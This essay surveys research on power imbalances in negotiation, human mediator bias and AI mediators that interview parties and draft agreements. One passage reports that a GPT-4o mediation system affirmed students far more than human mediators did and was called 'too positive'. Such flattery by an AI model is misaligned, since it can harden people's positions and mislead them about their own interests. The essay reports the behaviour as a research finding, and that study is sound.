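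Whether the stronger negotiators knew of their advantage doesn't resolve the conflict between the studies, though. Pinkley and colleagues did not forbid negotiators to reveal their fallbacks, so some of the stronger ones may have learned of their advantage, yet the unequal pairs did well.

The effect of unequal power also depends on the negotiators' motivation. In another experiment, business students negotiated face to face in pairs where neither, one or both members could leave and start talks with somebody else. The researchers told members of some pairs to maximize their own results and members of others to consider the other side's results as well. Among the self-interested pairs, those where only one member could leave behaved more competitively and had lower joint gains than those where both or neither could. Among the pairs told to consider both sides, letting only one member leave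 did not have these effects. Since pairs where both could leave did about as well as pairs where neither could, the harm came from the inequality rather than from having alternatives.

Goodwill isn't enough, however. *Influence of social motives on integrative negotiation* (2000), a meta-analysis of 28 studies, supports dual concern theory, which holds that negotiators solve problems together when they care about the other side's results and are also unwilling to give in on their own. A considerate supplier that simply gives in has no need to look for a trade. Goodwill may also weaken if one side can hurt the other. In *Social motives and trust in integrative negotiation*, De Dreu, Giebels and Van De Vliert predicted that even cooperative negotiators would trust each other less and exchange less information about their priorities when they had more power to punish. A retailer that can damage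 a supplier's reputation has this power as well as a good fallback.

Of the three explanations, knowledge and motivation have better support than the size of the gap, because experimenters varied each of them while keeping the rest of the situation the same. It would still be wrong to tell a mediator that inequality generally reduces joint gains, or that it generally doesn't. The most worrying cases seem to be selfish negotiators when only one side has an exit option, and stronger negotiators who know their advantage. Both are easy to imagine outside the laboratory. Boothby and colleagues point out that most negotiation research uses simplified simulations between strangers, and that having a worse outside option in a laboratory is not the same as negotiating with one's boss. Employees, for example, have to keep working with a boss they have annoyed.

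### Why the weaker side risks more by revealing its priorities

The party with the worse fallback risks more by revealing its priorities. Suppose that if neither the retailer nor the supplier revealed anything, they would split both issues in half and get 50 points each. If the retailer reveals that it cares most about delivery and the supplier tries to exploit this, the retailer can walk away and still have 50, so it loses nothing by talking. If the supplier reveals that it badly wants quick payment, the retailer can demand complete flexibility on delivery and concede only half of the payment issue, which leaves the supplier with 35 points. That is worse than the 50 it would have got by keeping quiet, but the supplier would still sign because its fallback is 10.

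On the other hand, the supplier has more reason to look for a trade. The full trade would give it 60 points more than no deal, compared with 20 for the retailer, so it loses more if the talks collapse. It also has fewer ways to gain by making threats, since the retailer can find another supplier more easily than the supplier can find another large customer.

The students in the lease experiment behaved roughly as this reasoning suggests. Among buyers with detailed cost information, those without a fallback revealed more about their priorities and asked for cooperation about four times as often as those with one. The buyers who had both detailed information and a fallback made the most threats, and their suppliers threatened them in return. Van den Abbeele and colleagues conclude that power can keep negotiators from sharing information and so make outcomes less effective. They have good evidence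 that behavior changed, but the difference in joint profits was not statistically significant.

Weaker negotiators don't always create more value. The student thesis *Expanding the Pie in Negotiations* tested whether powerless negotiators are more willing than powerful ones to increase the total value by adding issues on which they themselves lose points. Power raised negotiators' individual scores but had no effect on how much value the pairs created.

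In the lease experiment, buyers who revealed more about their priorities made more profit only if they had detailed information. The researchers scored each buyer 0 for revealing nothing about its costs, 1 for revealing which issues mattered most and 2 for also giving the figures. Each additional point went with about €230 more profit for buyers with detailed information and about €470 less for buyers with only rough information. Because the buyers chose how much to reveal, other differences between them may explain part of this. But it's plausible that a buyer who doesn't know exactly what each term is worth gives away useful information and then can't judge the other side's offer.

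The researchers found no significant difference in how much revealing priorities helped buyers with and without a fallback. This is weak evidence against the argument that disclosure is riskier for the weaker side, since the suppliers didn't know which buyers were weak. It suggests that a weaker party can sometimes disclose its priorities safely if its fallback stays hidden. In practice, it is hard to disclose one without revealing the other. A supplier can say that it prefers quick payment to a fixed delivery schedule without admitting that it has hardly any other customers, but if the retailer asks why payment is so urgent, an honest answer may reveal how weak its fallback is.

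## What happens to weaker parties under human mediators

A weaker party might confide in a mediator if being open with the other side seems too risky. This helps only if the parties tell the mediator the truth and believe what the mediator tells them, and game theorists have found reasons to doubt both. There is less evidence on the terms weaker parties get. In one New Mexico court, minority men who brought small claims got less in mediation than white men with similar cases, while judges' awards showed no clear gap.

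### Why a party might believe only a mediator on its side

Mediators often warn one party that the other will walk away unless it gets more. Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, asked when a party should believe such a warning. In Kydd's model, two states dispute something they can divide, such as territory. The first doesn't know how badly a war would hurt the second, so it doesn't know how much it must concede to prevent one. A mediator with some information about this advises the first state, which then makes an offer, and the second state either accepts it or goes to war. The mediator wants to prevent war, and counts as unbiased if they don't care about the terms.

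The retailer and the supplier can illustrate the argument, since walking away from a deal is the commercial equivalent of going to war. Suppose the supplier must choose between insisting on the full trade, worth 70 points to each side, and conceding part of the payment issue, which would give the retailer 76 points and the supplier 56. The supplier thinks there is one chance in five that the retailer has a rival offer worth 75 points. A retailer with a rival offer would accept only the concession, while a retailer without one would accept either. Insisting gives the supplier 70 points four times out of five and its fallback of 10 otherwise, an average of 58, which is slightly better than the certain 56 from conceding. The supplier therefore insists, and the talks fail one time in five.

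The supplier could do better with a mediator who had looked into the retailer's position and judged it correctly nine times out of ten. If the supplier believed the mediator, it would insist when told there was no rival offer and concede when told there was one. Its average would rise to about 65 points, and the talks would fail only 2 percent of the time.

A mediator who only wants a deal has no reason to be honest. If the mediator thinks there is no rival offer and says so, there is still about a 3 percent risk that the mediator is wrong and the talks will collapse. Telling the supplier to concede removes that risk, so the mediator would advise conceding in every case. A supplier that understood this would ignore the advice.

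A mediator who also wants the supplier to do well has a reason not to give false warnings, since they would usually lose the supplier 14 points. The supplier can therefore believe this mediator's advice to concede. But Kydd found that the bias can be too strong. A mediator who cared a great deal about the terms and little about a breakdown would tell the supplier to hold out even when the supplier, knowing the same facts, would rather concede.

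Kydd's examples come from diplomacy. In 1982 the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, had Argentina's leader told that Britain would fight for the Falkland Islands. The warning was true, but Haig sympathized with Britain, and the Argentine leader didn't believe it. In 1999 the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade while Russian officials were warning Serbia's president to take a NATO ground invasion seriously. Serbia gave way, Kydd argues, because it trusted Russia as a friend. Kydd acknowledges that another scholar disputes this explanation.

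In this model, a friendly mediator helps a party partly by persuading it to give something up. Kydd cites Gelpi's study of international crises between 1918 and 1988, in which challengers did worse when they were allied with the mediator. Many of those mediators were great powers that could also have used threats and rewards, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of trusted advice.

The argument assumes that mediators will lie whenever it suits them. *When Can Mediators Build Trust?* (Kydd, 2006) later modeled mediators who want to preserve a reputation for honesty, which can make them more credible. That model was about a different task, building trust between the parties, and a mediator biased toward one side was ineffective at it. *Asymmetric Information, Mediation, and Conflict Management* (Rauchhaus, 2006) used a model and data on past conflicts and concluded that impartial mediators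 generally do better than biased ones, though it defined bias differently. So Kydd's first result shows that even a mediator's desire for an agreement can give a party reason to distrust the mediator's advice, but it doesn't show that bias is generally useful.

### Why a party might not tell a mediator the truth

The mediator in Kydd's model already knows something about the other side. Fey and Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, asked what happens when the mediator has to learn everything from the parties. Suppose the mediator asks the retailer in a caucus whether it has a rival offer. If the supplier will believe the mediator, a retailer with no offer gains by inventing one, because it then gets 76 points instead of 70. If the supplier will ignore the mediator, the retailer has no reason to lie, but telling the truth has no effect either.

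Fey and Ramsay proved that this problem is general. The parties can reach exactly the same outcomes by talking directly as they can through a mediator, regardless of the mediator's bias or the number of private meetings. The proof applies when each party's secret is how much it would lose without a deal, when either party can refuse any settlement, and when the mediator has no outside information and cannot offer rewards or threaten punishments.

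The proof shows how the parties could replace the mediator. A mediator takes each side's report and recommends what each should do, perhaps using a lottery to choose among several recommendations. The parties could instead announce their reports to each other, along with a random number each between 0 and 1. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. As long as one party picks its number at random, the result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the other party can't rig it. They use the result to run the same lottery the mediator would have run, and if either party departs from the recommendation, both refuse to settle. A party that had a reason to be honest with the mediator has the same reason to be honest here.

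Some evidence supports the claim that mediators need their own information. Fey and Ramsay report that Savun (2008) rated mediators by how much independent information they were likely to have, based on their embassies, trade and alliances. The predicted chance of success was about 40 percent for the best-informed mediators and 1 percent for those with no independent information. Fey and Ramsay also reanalyzed data on 688 international disputes and found that mediators who only passed on information had no significant effect on whether a dispute ended.

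An experiment by Wilkenfeld and colleagues is harder to interpret. In it, 212 students simulated a border dispute between Ecuador and Peru. Some pairs had a mediator who could only relay messages and act as a sounding board. These pairs reached agreement more often than pairs without a mediator, but did not get better results. Fey and Ramsay count this as support for their theorem, although it gives no reason to expect more agreements either.

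The theorem covers disputes in which the parties' interests directly conflict, and Fey and Ramsay say that it fails in some other situations, so it does not rule out mediators finding integrative agreements. A retailer that admits it cares most about delivery may gain from the trade that follows, but admitting that it has no rival offer only weakens its position. The theorem therefore gives more reason to doubt what parties tell a mediator about their fallbacks than what they say about their priorities.

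*Shuttle Diplomacy* (Gottardi and Mezzetti, 2024) presents a newer, more optimistic model, in which the parties don't fully know at first what a settlement is worth to them. The mediator goes back and forth between them, helping each one work this out in private while proposing terms. This always leads to an efficient settlement, which a one-step procedure cannot guarantee. The model also guarantees a fair split, but only if the parties' possible values for a settlement follow the same pattern at the start. A retailer with many known alternatives and a supplier with few may not meet that condition.

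### How bias affects acceptance and terms

Even a generous proposal can fail if it comes from a mediator whom a party distrusts. *General Alignment and Overt Support in Biased Mediation* (Wittmer, Carnevale and Walker, 1991) reports an experiment that separated bias in a mediator's interests from bias in the mediator's recommendations. Participants dealt with a mediator who benefited either when they did well or when they did badly, and who then recommended terms that were favorable, even-handed or unfavorable to them. Participants mistrusted favorable recommendations from a mediator whose interests opposed theirs, which the researchers called a "Trojan horse effect", and rated such mediators less acceptable. The results also suggested that people take an unfavorable recommendation better from a mediator whose interests match their own, as Kydd's model would predict. If the retailer chose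 and paid the mediator, the supplier might reject a good proposal because of who made it.

A mediator who tries to support a weaker party may also lose the trust of the stronger one, who can see that help as bias. *Disputing Neutrality When Mediation Empowerment Is Perceived as Bias* describes a dispute between Sheila, who said she had made a loan, and Doreen. The mediator repeatedly remarked on how stressful the situation must be for Sheila, and Doreen accused the mediator of bias for never offering her the same sympathy.

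In civil wars, bias may also affect what the agreement contains. *Who Brings Which Peace?* (Svensson, 2009) argues that neutral mediators, who get involved mainly to end the war, have a reason to rush an agreement at the expense of its quality, while biased mediators take more care to include terms that protect their own side. In a passage quoted by E-International Relations, Svensson concludes that neutral mediators don't produce agreements with the political or territorial power sharing that outsiders value. The essay quoting him objects to judging mediators only by what an agreement says. Neutral and biased mediators may also take on different wars, a possibility Svensson examined in the same study.

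Power sharing can protect a rebel group that would otherwise have to rely on a government's promises. But a biased mediator protects the side it favors, which may be the government. Svensson's argument therefore supports using a biased mediator to help the weaker party only if one that favors that party is available. The criticism of neutral mediators applies more widely, because any party pressed to sign quickly may not get the protections it needs.

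### Whether informality exposes weaker parties

In ordinary legal disputes, critics worry more about unintended, unnoticed prejudice than about mediators with a declared interest. Delgado, Dunn and colleagues (1985) argued in *Fairness and Formality* that informal ways of settling disputes are likely to increase prejudice, especially against people with little power. As LaFree and Rack later summarized the argument, people may hold prejudices anywhere, but a setting can restrain or encourage them. Courts have procedural rules and norms of fairness that discourage people from acting on prejudice, while mediation is private and often conducted without reference to the law.

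In a 1972 experiment, Thibaut, Walker and Lind gave male law students a test case with a list of lawful and unlawful factors and told them to consider only the lawful ones. Even students who admitted a personal bias gave less weight to the unlawful factors. This suggests that explicit rules can restrain bias, though the experiment did not involve mediators.

Trina Grillo's *The Mediation Alternative* (1991) made a related case about women. Grillo belonged to a group of feminist legal scholars who suspected that women settle for less in mediation because they value relationships more than money. Carol Izumi's *Implicit Bias and the Illusion of Mediator Neutrality* (2010) examined implicit bias in mediators. Implicit bias is the automatic association of stereotypes with a social group, and it can affect people who sincerely want to be fair. The law firm Foster Garvey cites the article for the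 finding that mediators often let personal bias and their view of who deserves to win influence them, and steer toward outcomes they favor.

Defenders of mediation reply that critics compare it with an idealized court. Craver (2017), in *Do Alternative Dispute Resolution Procedures Disadvantage Women and Minorities?*, argues that stereotypes also influence judges and jurors, and that well-prepared women and minorities can negotiate good terms. The point about judges and jurors is fair, but the argument offers little to people who cannot prepare well. Delgado (2019), in *The Unbearable Lightness of Alternative Dispute Resolution*, maintains that informal settings inherently disadvantage women and minorities.

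Another defense of mediation concerns how outcomes are measured. In small claims cases, people who admit owing part of a debt are more likely to settle in mediation, so claimants there may appear to do better or worse because of what the other side had already conceded. Neil Vidmar therefore subtracted the admitted amount before comparing results. If a tenant sues a landlord for $1,000, the landlord admits owing $400 and they settle at $600, the tenant has won $200 of the $600 in dispute, or a third, although the settlement is 60 percent of the claim. On this measure, Vidmar found that consumers and tenants did as well as more powerful parties in both mediation and court. LaFree and Rack note that the mediation he studied lasted only 10 to 30 minutes and that the mediators told parties what a court would probably decide, so it was closer to a trial than most mediation is.

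### The MetroCourt study

LaFree and Rack, in *The Effects of Participants' Ethnicity and Gender on Monetary Outcomes* (1996), tested the critics' argument using small-claims cases in Albuquerque, New Mexico, where the court heard claims of up to $5,000. They said they could find no earlier published study that compared how much money minorities got in mediated and court-decided civil cases. They collected 323 cases that judges decided and 280 that went to mediation in 1990 and 1991. Pairs of trained volunteers conducted the mediations, which typically lasted 70 minutes, and were told not to give opinions on settlements or likely court decisions.

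The researchers calculated the amount awarded or agreed as a percentage of the amount claimed. A higher percentage is better for the claimant and worse for the respondent, the person being sued. After removing cases with no agreement, mainly nonmonetary terms or missing information, they had 306 court cases and 153 mediated ones. "Anglo" means non-Hispanic white, and most of the minority participants were Hispanic. The table gives the average percentages.

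| Group | As claimant: court | As claimant: mediation | As respondent: court | As respondent: mediation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minority women | 65 | 46 | 75 | 65 |
| Minority men | 55 | 40 | 69 | 66 |
| Anglo women | 60 | 69 | 68 | 49 |
| Anglo men | 74 | 71 | 57 | 62 |

Minority claimants got much less than Anglo men in mediation. But the groups tended to bring different kinds of cases. For example, Anglo men were more likely to be collecting commercial debts, which usually recover a higher percentage. LaFree and Rack therefore controlled for nine features of each case, including its size, whether it was a debt collection and whether either side had a lawyer.

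This removed all the statistically significant ethnic and gender differences in court. In mediation, minority men still received about 20 percentage points less of their claims than Anglo men. The gap for minority women fell to about 15 points and was no longer significant, though it was significant on Vidmar's measure. Minority respondents did not pay significantly more. Anglo women did not do significantly worse than Anglo men as claimants, and as respondents they paid about 15 points less, which was borderline significant. The study therefore supports Delgado's concern about minorities, at least as claimants, but not the idea that mediation disadvantages women in general.

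It also gives the defenders some support on a different kind of power, which is experience. People who go to court often, such as debt collectors and lawyers, have experience that an ordinary claimant lacks. Having a lawyer raised a claimant's result by about 28 percentage points in court, but by only 3 or 4 points in mediation, which was not significant. Debt collection cases, however, did better by more than 20 points in both settings. So mediation appeared to reduce the advantage of having a lawyer, but it did not remove the advantage in debt collection cases.

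The people who settled may have differed from those who went to trial in ways that the nine features don't capture. The researchers selected cases for mediation at random, but the parties could refuse it, and about a quarter of the court cases had already been through an unsuccessful mediation. The data also come from a single city and are more than thirty years old.

### Biased mediators and unequal parties

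An ethnic gap in mediated settlements can arise without biased mediators, because a mediator who treats both sides alike will pass on differences in what the parties expect, demand and concede. For example, minority claimants with worse prospects in court might settle for less even under a fair mediator. Worse prospects in court don't explain the Albuquerque gap well, because judges' awards showed no significant ethnic gap in comparable cases. Some claimants may still have expected a judge to treat them badly, or have needed the money sooner.

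LaFree and Rack found evidence that both the parties and the mediators contributed to minority claimants' disadvantage. Respondents admitted less liability to minority claimants before the session and conceded less to them during it. A mediator could pass on that resistance without sharing any prejudice behind it. Anglo mediators also seemed more likely to treat an Anglo's claim for money as fixed and a minority claimant's as negotiable. In one case, a Hispanic man had witnesses to vandalism by his Anglo neighbors, who had already confessed to most of it. The two Anglo mediators described him as "rigid and authoritarian" and concentrated on helping the neighbors clarify what they wanted.

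The results also varied with the mediators' ethnicity. With two Anglo mediators, Anglo claimants received 72 percent of their claims on average and minority claimants 37 percent. With one Anglo and one minority mediator, the figures were 76 and 41 percent. With two minority mediators, they were 61 and 50 percent, and the difference was not significant. If the gap had come only from inequality between the parties, it should have been about the same under all three pairings.

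This is the study's best evidence of mediator bias, but it is not conclusive. Each kind of pair handled only 14 to 18 cases with minority claimants. Respondents may also have behaved differently in front of minority mediators, even if the mediators did nothing different. The gap narrowed partly because Anglo claimants received less, so it's unclear which pairs came closest to a fair result.

A mediator can also harm a weaker party without favoring the other side, by being too eager for an agreement. In six cases where two women mediated, minority women who brought claims got, on average, only 6 percent of the money they asked for. An average from so few cases may not mean much, but the full sample had ten cases with such mediators and claimants, and nine settled during the session and the tenth immediately afterward. LaFree and Rack suspected that when the respondent refused to pay and the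 claimant was open to other terms, female mediators were more likely than male ones to encourage a settlement instead of sending the case back to court. They recommended that mediators give up their power to bring about an agreement when negotiations are too unequal.

Some claimants may have wanted something other than money. Minority claimants accepted mainly nonmonetary terms about twice as often as Anglo claimants, and were more satisfied when they did. In a later book on Latino and Anglo bargaining, Rack argued that the two groups pursue money differently, and that it is wrong to assume everyone tries equally hard to maximize their own share. However, the percentages above exclude cases with mainly nonmonetary terms, so claimants' other priorities can explain the gap only if they also led people to accept less money in the remaining cases.

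The parties' satisfaction ratings would not have revealed the gap. Hermann, LaFree and colleagues (1993) found in *MetroCourt Project Final Report* that minority women were the most satisfied group in mediation, although they tended to receive less as claimants and pay more as respondents. White women paid less in mediation and were the least satisfied. One Hispanic business owner rated herself "very satisfied" with the outcome after she sued an Anglo businessman over a damaged silver belt buckle and settled for something other than money. Yet she told the researchers that she was not happy with the result and had been uncomfortable confronting him.

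## How an AI mediator learns what each side wants

To suggest a trade between the retailer and the supplier, an AI mediator has to find out how each weighs delivery against payment. To divide the gains by a rule such as Nash's, it also needs to know their fallbacks. Few people can put numbers on their priorities or fallbacks, and some have good reason to hide them. Developers have therefore built systems that interview people in private and estimate their preferences from the conversation.

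### Interviewing one party

Bergen and Kraus tested such an interview in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*. Their system prepares one person for an upcoming mediation, a step that human mediators often skip. The paper cites a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent had no substantive contact with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61 percent had none in family cases.

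The system has four modules, which all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o with different instructions. A dialogue module interviews the person about their preferences and priorities, then about the other side's point of view and the person's own emotions and confidence. Its instructions forbid it to suggest outcomes. A prediction module reads the conversation and estimates eleven ratings on a scale from 1 to 5. A critic module checks each message before the person sees it and sends back any that run too long or ask more than one question. A summary module writes a one-page report for a human mediator. The report ranks the person's preferences and separates the points they won't give up from those where they are flexible.

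In the first study, 38 students each played one of three roommates in a dispute over chores, quiet hours and guests. They talked for eight to ten minutes, 20 with the AI system and 18 with professional human mediators. The typical error (root mean square) in estimating the students' ratings was 0.61 points for the AI system and 0.95 for the human mediators. The AI system's estimates improved as the conversation went on.

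That is a clear advantage, but it is limited evidence of an ability to find trades, because only three of the eleven ratings concerned the importance of chores, guests and quiet hours. The others covered things like frustration, trust in the mediator and confidence in the outcome, and the paper doesn't report the error for the three issues separately. None of the ratings covered the person's fallback. A mediator could therefore judge someone's mood well and still not know what they would give up for a quiet evening.

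The AI system also flattered students much more. About 36.6 percent of its messages affirmed something the student had said, compared with 18.9 percent of the human mediators' messages, and students often called it "too positive". After talking to it, students rated the three issues as 0.20 points more important on average, while those who had talked to a human rated them 0.36 points less important. Bergen and Kraus take the rise as a sign that students were hardening their positions and the fall as a sign that they had become more flexible.

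Flexibility isn't always good for a weaker party, though. A supplier that cares less about everything after talking to a mediator may concede more instead of looking for a trade. A rise or fall in how much a person cares about all the issues also doesn't show which of them they would trade away. Knowing whether the conversation made the differences between the issues clearer would have been more useful.

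For the second study, the researchers told the dialogue module to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask about backup plans, and made the critic stricter. The critic intervened on 22.2 percent of messages, up from 2.6 percent, and affirmation fell to 16.8 percent among 22 new students. The paper doesn't report whether their importance ratings fell too, so the link between flattery and digging in remains a guess. The students became significantly more confident about negotiating, but their trust in the mediator no longer rose significantly. With so few students, and no random assignment between the two versions, this may be chance. If it is real, it matters, because people who trust a mediator less will probably confide less. (The dialogue module also had instructions not to mention being an AI when it introduced itself, and to acknowledge it if asked.)

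The system interviewed only one side. The other two roommates were fictional, the system had no information about what they wanted, and no negotiation followed. Bergen and Kraus chose this design so that the same system could prepare every party at once, but acknowledge that the system can't by itself find trades that depend on the other side's preferences. Their results are evidence that an AI system can interview people competently, but not that better estimates lead to better or fairer agreements.

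### Turning preferences into scores

Mediator.ai, an online service launched in April 2026, goes on to draft the agreement. Its developer, writing as sanity (2026), described the method in *Show HN*, a launch announcement on the forum Hacker News. The developer came across the Nash solution while looking for a systematic way to reach a prenuptial agreement. But the solution requires a function that scores any set of terms for each party, and even experts have trouble writing one. According to sanity, language models aren't good at producing such scores directly either, but they are good at comparing drafts, and many comparisons can be turned into scores.

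One way for an AI mediator to learn what each side wants is the Bradley-Terry model. *GENEGO*, an AI agent that negotiates for one side, uses it to estimate its opponent's preferences from the conversation. The model gives each option a strength, and the chance that one option is preferred to another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. If a language model predicts in three out of four comparisons that the supplier would prefer fast payment to a fixed schedule, fast payment gets three times the strength of the fixed schedule.

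Mediator.ai feeds the parties' preferences into a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modeled on evolution. Such an algorithm scores a set of drafts, keeps the best, and combines and alters them to produce new ones. One draft might give the retailer full flexibility on delivery, and another the supplier payment within ten days. A draft with both terms would score well for both companies and be kept for the next round. If the score is the product of the parties' estimated gains, the drafts should move toward the Nash solution.

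The weak point is converting comparisons into scores. A comparison shows which draft a party prefers but not by how much, and Nash's formula requires the size of the preference. Suppose two drafts are identical except that one pays the supplier a day sooner. A competent language model would choose the faster one every time. The Bradley-Terry model would then assign the two drafts very different values, even if the supplier cares little about one day, because it infers value from how consistently the language model chooses.

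Economists avoid this problem by asking people to compare a certain outcome with a gamble. If the supplier is equally happy with a draft or a coin toss that gives it either everything it wants or no deal, then the draft's value to the supplier is exactly halfway between those two outcomes. An AI mediator could ask such questions, though many people find them strange. The answers would also place the fallback on the same scale as the drafts, which the Nash solution requires.

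*Cooperative Bargaining Games Without Utilities* proposes a mediator that doesn't use scores and needs to know only the direction in which each party most wants to change the current draft. The retailer would ask mostly for more flexible delivery, and the supplier mostly for faster payment. Rescaling a party's scores, even unevenly, doesn't change the method's answer as long as better outcomes still score higher, whereas uneven rescaling can change the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions. The method therefore suits a mediator that can learn which changes people want but not how strongly they want them.

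### When the estimates are wrong

Even if both parties are honest, a mistake about the weaker one can do more damage. Suppose an AI mediator wrongly estimates that the supplier shares the retailer's priorities, with 70 points on delivery and 30 on payment. There would then seem to be nothing to trade, and Nash's formula would rate all deals worth 70 points to the retailer equally. One of those deals is the full trade, which is really worth 70 points to the supplier. Another gives the retailer everything it wants on payment and four sevenths of what it wants on delivery, which leaves the supplier with less than 13 points. The supplier would still have reason to sign, because its fallback is worth 10.

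If the AI mediator made the same mistake about the retailer, it might propose a deal really worth only 30 points to the retailer. The retailer would refuse and keep the 50 points it has without a deal. The right to refuse therefore protects the stronger party from a mediator's errors much better than it protects the weaker one.

The weaker party's interests may also be harder to learn. A large retailer probably has a purchasing department that can say what a late delivery costs, while a small supplier's owner may know only that the last few months have been very difficult. In Van den Abbeele and colleagues' lease experiment, buyers with only a rough idea of their costs accepted deals worth less than their fallback. A mediator can't get figures from someone who doesn't have them, but it can help work them out, for example by asking what the supplier pays to borrow while it waits for an invoice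 to be paid. This may take many more questions for the supplier than for the retailer, which UNCITRAL's idea of fair treatment allows. The language model may also give more weight to people who express themselves well, which experimenters can test by changing only the wording of an answer.

### Why parties might exaggerate

A party can also mislead the mediator on purpose. If the retailer and the supplier honestly report their fallbacks of 50 and 10, the Nash solution gives the retailer about 72.9 points and the supplier about 63.3. Suppose the retailer instead falsely claims that another supplier has offered it a deal worth 65. The mediator then maximizes (r − 65) × (s − 10) and proposes about 80.4 points for the retailer and 45.8 for the supplier. The lie raises the retailer's score by 7.5 points and lowers the supplier's by 17.5. The supplier, which is the weaker party, sees its share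 of the total gain over the true fallbacks drop from 70 percent to 54 percent.

The supplier can lie too, but equal lies still favor the retailer. If each side exaggerates its fallback by 15 points, the proposal gives the retailer about 77.1 points and the supplier about 53.3, so the retailer does better than if both had been honest. This is because the retailer's extra points come from the payment issue, where the supplier loses 7 points for every 3 the retailer gains.

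A party can also gain by misstating its priorities, because the Nash solution depends on the proportions between its scores. If the retailer kept its fallback at 50 and claimed that delivery was worth 60 points and payment 40, it would seem to be giving up more on payment than it really was. The mediator would compensate it with a proposal worth about 79.1 points to the retailer by its true priorities and about 48.8 to the supplier. If both sides understated their main concern enough, the mediator would find nothing to trade.

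The risk of losing a deal can discourage exaggeration, but it discourages the supplier more, because the supplier has three times as much to lose. If the retailer claimed a fallback of 85 and the supplier claimed 40, no deal would satisfy both claims. An AI mediator that believed them would report that agreement was impossible, and the companies would lose the full trade. But a retailer that knows how few customers the supplier has can exaggerate quite safely. If the supplier honestly reported a fallback of 10, the retailer could claim up to about 95 points and a deal would still be possible.

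A cleverer procedure may not solve the problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) considered a seller who owns one object and a potential buyer. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not to the other, and the ranges of possible values overlap, so neither can be certain that a sale makes sense. Ideally, the object would be sold whenever the buyer values it more than the seller does. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no procedure can guarantee this if both parties take part voluntarily, each does what is best for itself, and nobody outside puts in money.

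The reason is that each side must do at least as well by being honest as by lying. A buyer who values the object highly must keep enough of the gain from the sale that understating its value isn't worthwhile, and a seller who values it little must keep enough that overstating its value isn't worthwhile. On average, these two shares add up to more than the total gain from the sale.

Suppose a buyer and a seller each value an object at some amount, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. In one simple procedure, both name a price at the same time, and if the buyer's price is higher, the object sells at the midpoint. The seller has a reason to ask for more than the object is worth to them, and the buyer has a reason to offer less. In equilibrium, the seller asks for $25 plus two thirds of their value, and the buyer offers about $8 plus two thirds of theirs. A seller who values the object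 at $40 therefore asks for about $52, and a buyer who values it at $60 offers about $48, so they miss a sale that, at $50, would have left each of them $10 better off.

In this example, a sale happens only if the buyer values the object by at least $25 more than the seller does. That rules out about 44 percent of the sales that would have benefited both parties, but these are the least valuable ones, so the parties still get about 84 percent of the possible gains. Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that no other procedure does better on average. An outsider could make every worthwhile sale possible by paying a subsidy of about $17 per negotiation, but the sales would produce only that much gain per negotiation on average.

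The proof applies to both human and AI mediators. For any way of negotiating, it is possible to build a mediator that asks both parties in confidence how much they value the item, then does what each would have done for itself. Because the mediator already acts as each party would, neither gains by lying to it. The proof therefore only has to show that no mediator who gets honest answers this way can arrange every worthwhile sale. A more capable language model wouldn't change that unless it could get information that the parties can't fake.

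The retailer and the supplier differ from this case because they have two issues to trade and no cash payment. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, showed that a second object can make fully efficient trade possible. If two companies each own one of two patents that are worth more together, either may be willing to pay more for the other's patent than the other needs to sell it, so such trade can be possible. If one company owns both patents, fully efficient trade is again impossible. If the objects can replace each other, efficient trade is possible only when one side starts with both. Figueroa and Skreta assume that the parties can pay each other money. Their result is a good reason not to call efficient agreement impossible in all complicated negotiations, but it doesn't show that people will be honest with a mediator who uses Nash's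 formula.

How tempted a party is to exaggerate its fallback depends partly on the mediator's choices. An AI mediator could ask the retailer for the rival offer in writing and ignore any claim without evidence. It could also propose the full trade regardless of the fallbacks. The retailer would then gain nothing by claiming its fallback is worth 65 instead of 50. It could still claim 75 and refuse to sign, and the mediator would have to decide whether to believe it. Interviewing the parties after they have signed a first deal also helps, because the fallback is then a contract both have read.

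### What one party can learn about the other

Parties have more reason to be honest in a private caucus if what they say stays there. An AI mediator that kept both conversations in one record might repeat to one party something the other had said. Developers can reduce this risk by using a separate copy of the model for each party and passing on only the estimates of what each party wants. Bergen and Kraus's system didn't have this problem because it talked to only one party, but its summary report would be valuable to an opponent because it lists where the person is flexible.

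A mediator's questions can also reveal what one side said in private. If the supplier tells the AI mediator in confidence that it is short of cash, and the mediator then asks the retailer whether it could pay within ten days in return for something else, the retailer may guess why. A good human mediator would ask about several terms at once to hide which one mattered. An AI mediator could do the same, but the interview would take longer.

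A mediator's proposal can reveal what a party told it in confidence. Suppose the retailer knows the supplier's priorities and knows that the AI mediator uses Nash's formula. If the retailer receives a proposal worth 72.9 points to itself, it can work backward and find that the supplier reported a fallback of 10. If the supplier had reported 20, the proposal would have been worth only about 70.7 points to the retailer. The retailer could then reject the proposal, return to direct talks and demand almost everything. Encryption and secure hardware can stop outsiders, or even the mediator's operator, from reading a caucus, but they don't prevent this inference.

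Repeated use makes it easier to infer the other side's fallback. A retailer that could keep changing its stated fallback and asking for new proposals would find that the mediator stopped producing deals at about 95.7 points, and could calculate the supplier's fallback from that. An AI mediator that made a single proposal, and told each side only whether both had accepted, would reveal less. But it could not correct its estimates after a refusal, and the supplier may need that correction more than the retailer does.

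### Typed interviews and people with less power

Private interviews by computer have a human precedent in the mediation of disputes between employees and their bosses. In *Mediating Hierarchical Labor Conflicts*, Bollen, Ittner and Euwema (2012) found that supervisors considered the mediation procedure fairer than subordinates did. Perceived fairness affected how effective subordinates thought the mediation was, but it did not affect supervisors' views of its effectiveness. In fifty Dutch cases of this kind, Bollen and colleagues also found that uncertainty about the mediation reduced subordinates' satisfaction more than supervisors'.

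Bollen and Euwema then looked at whether an online intake would help. Before the parties met, each typed answers to a human mediator without any contact with the other. *Hybrid mediation*, a set of edX course slides, lists the questions, which covered the type of conflict, the quality of the relationship, each side's interests and any solutions the person could think of. An AI mediator would ask similar questions.

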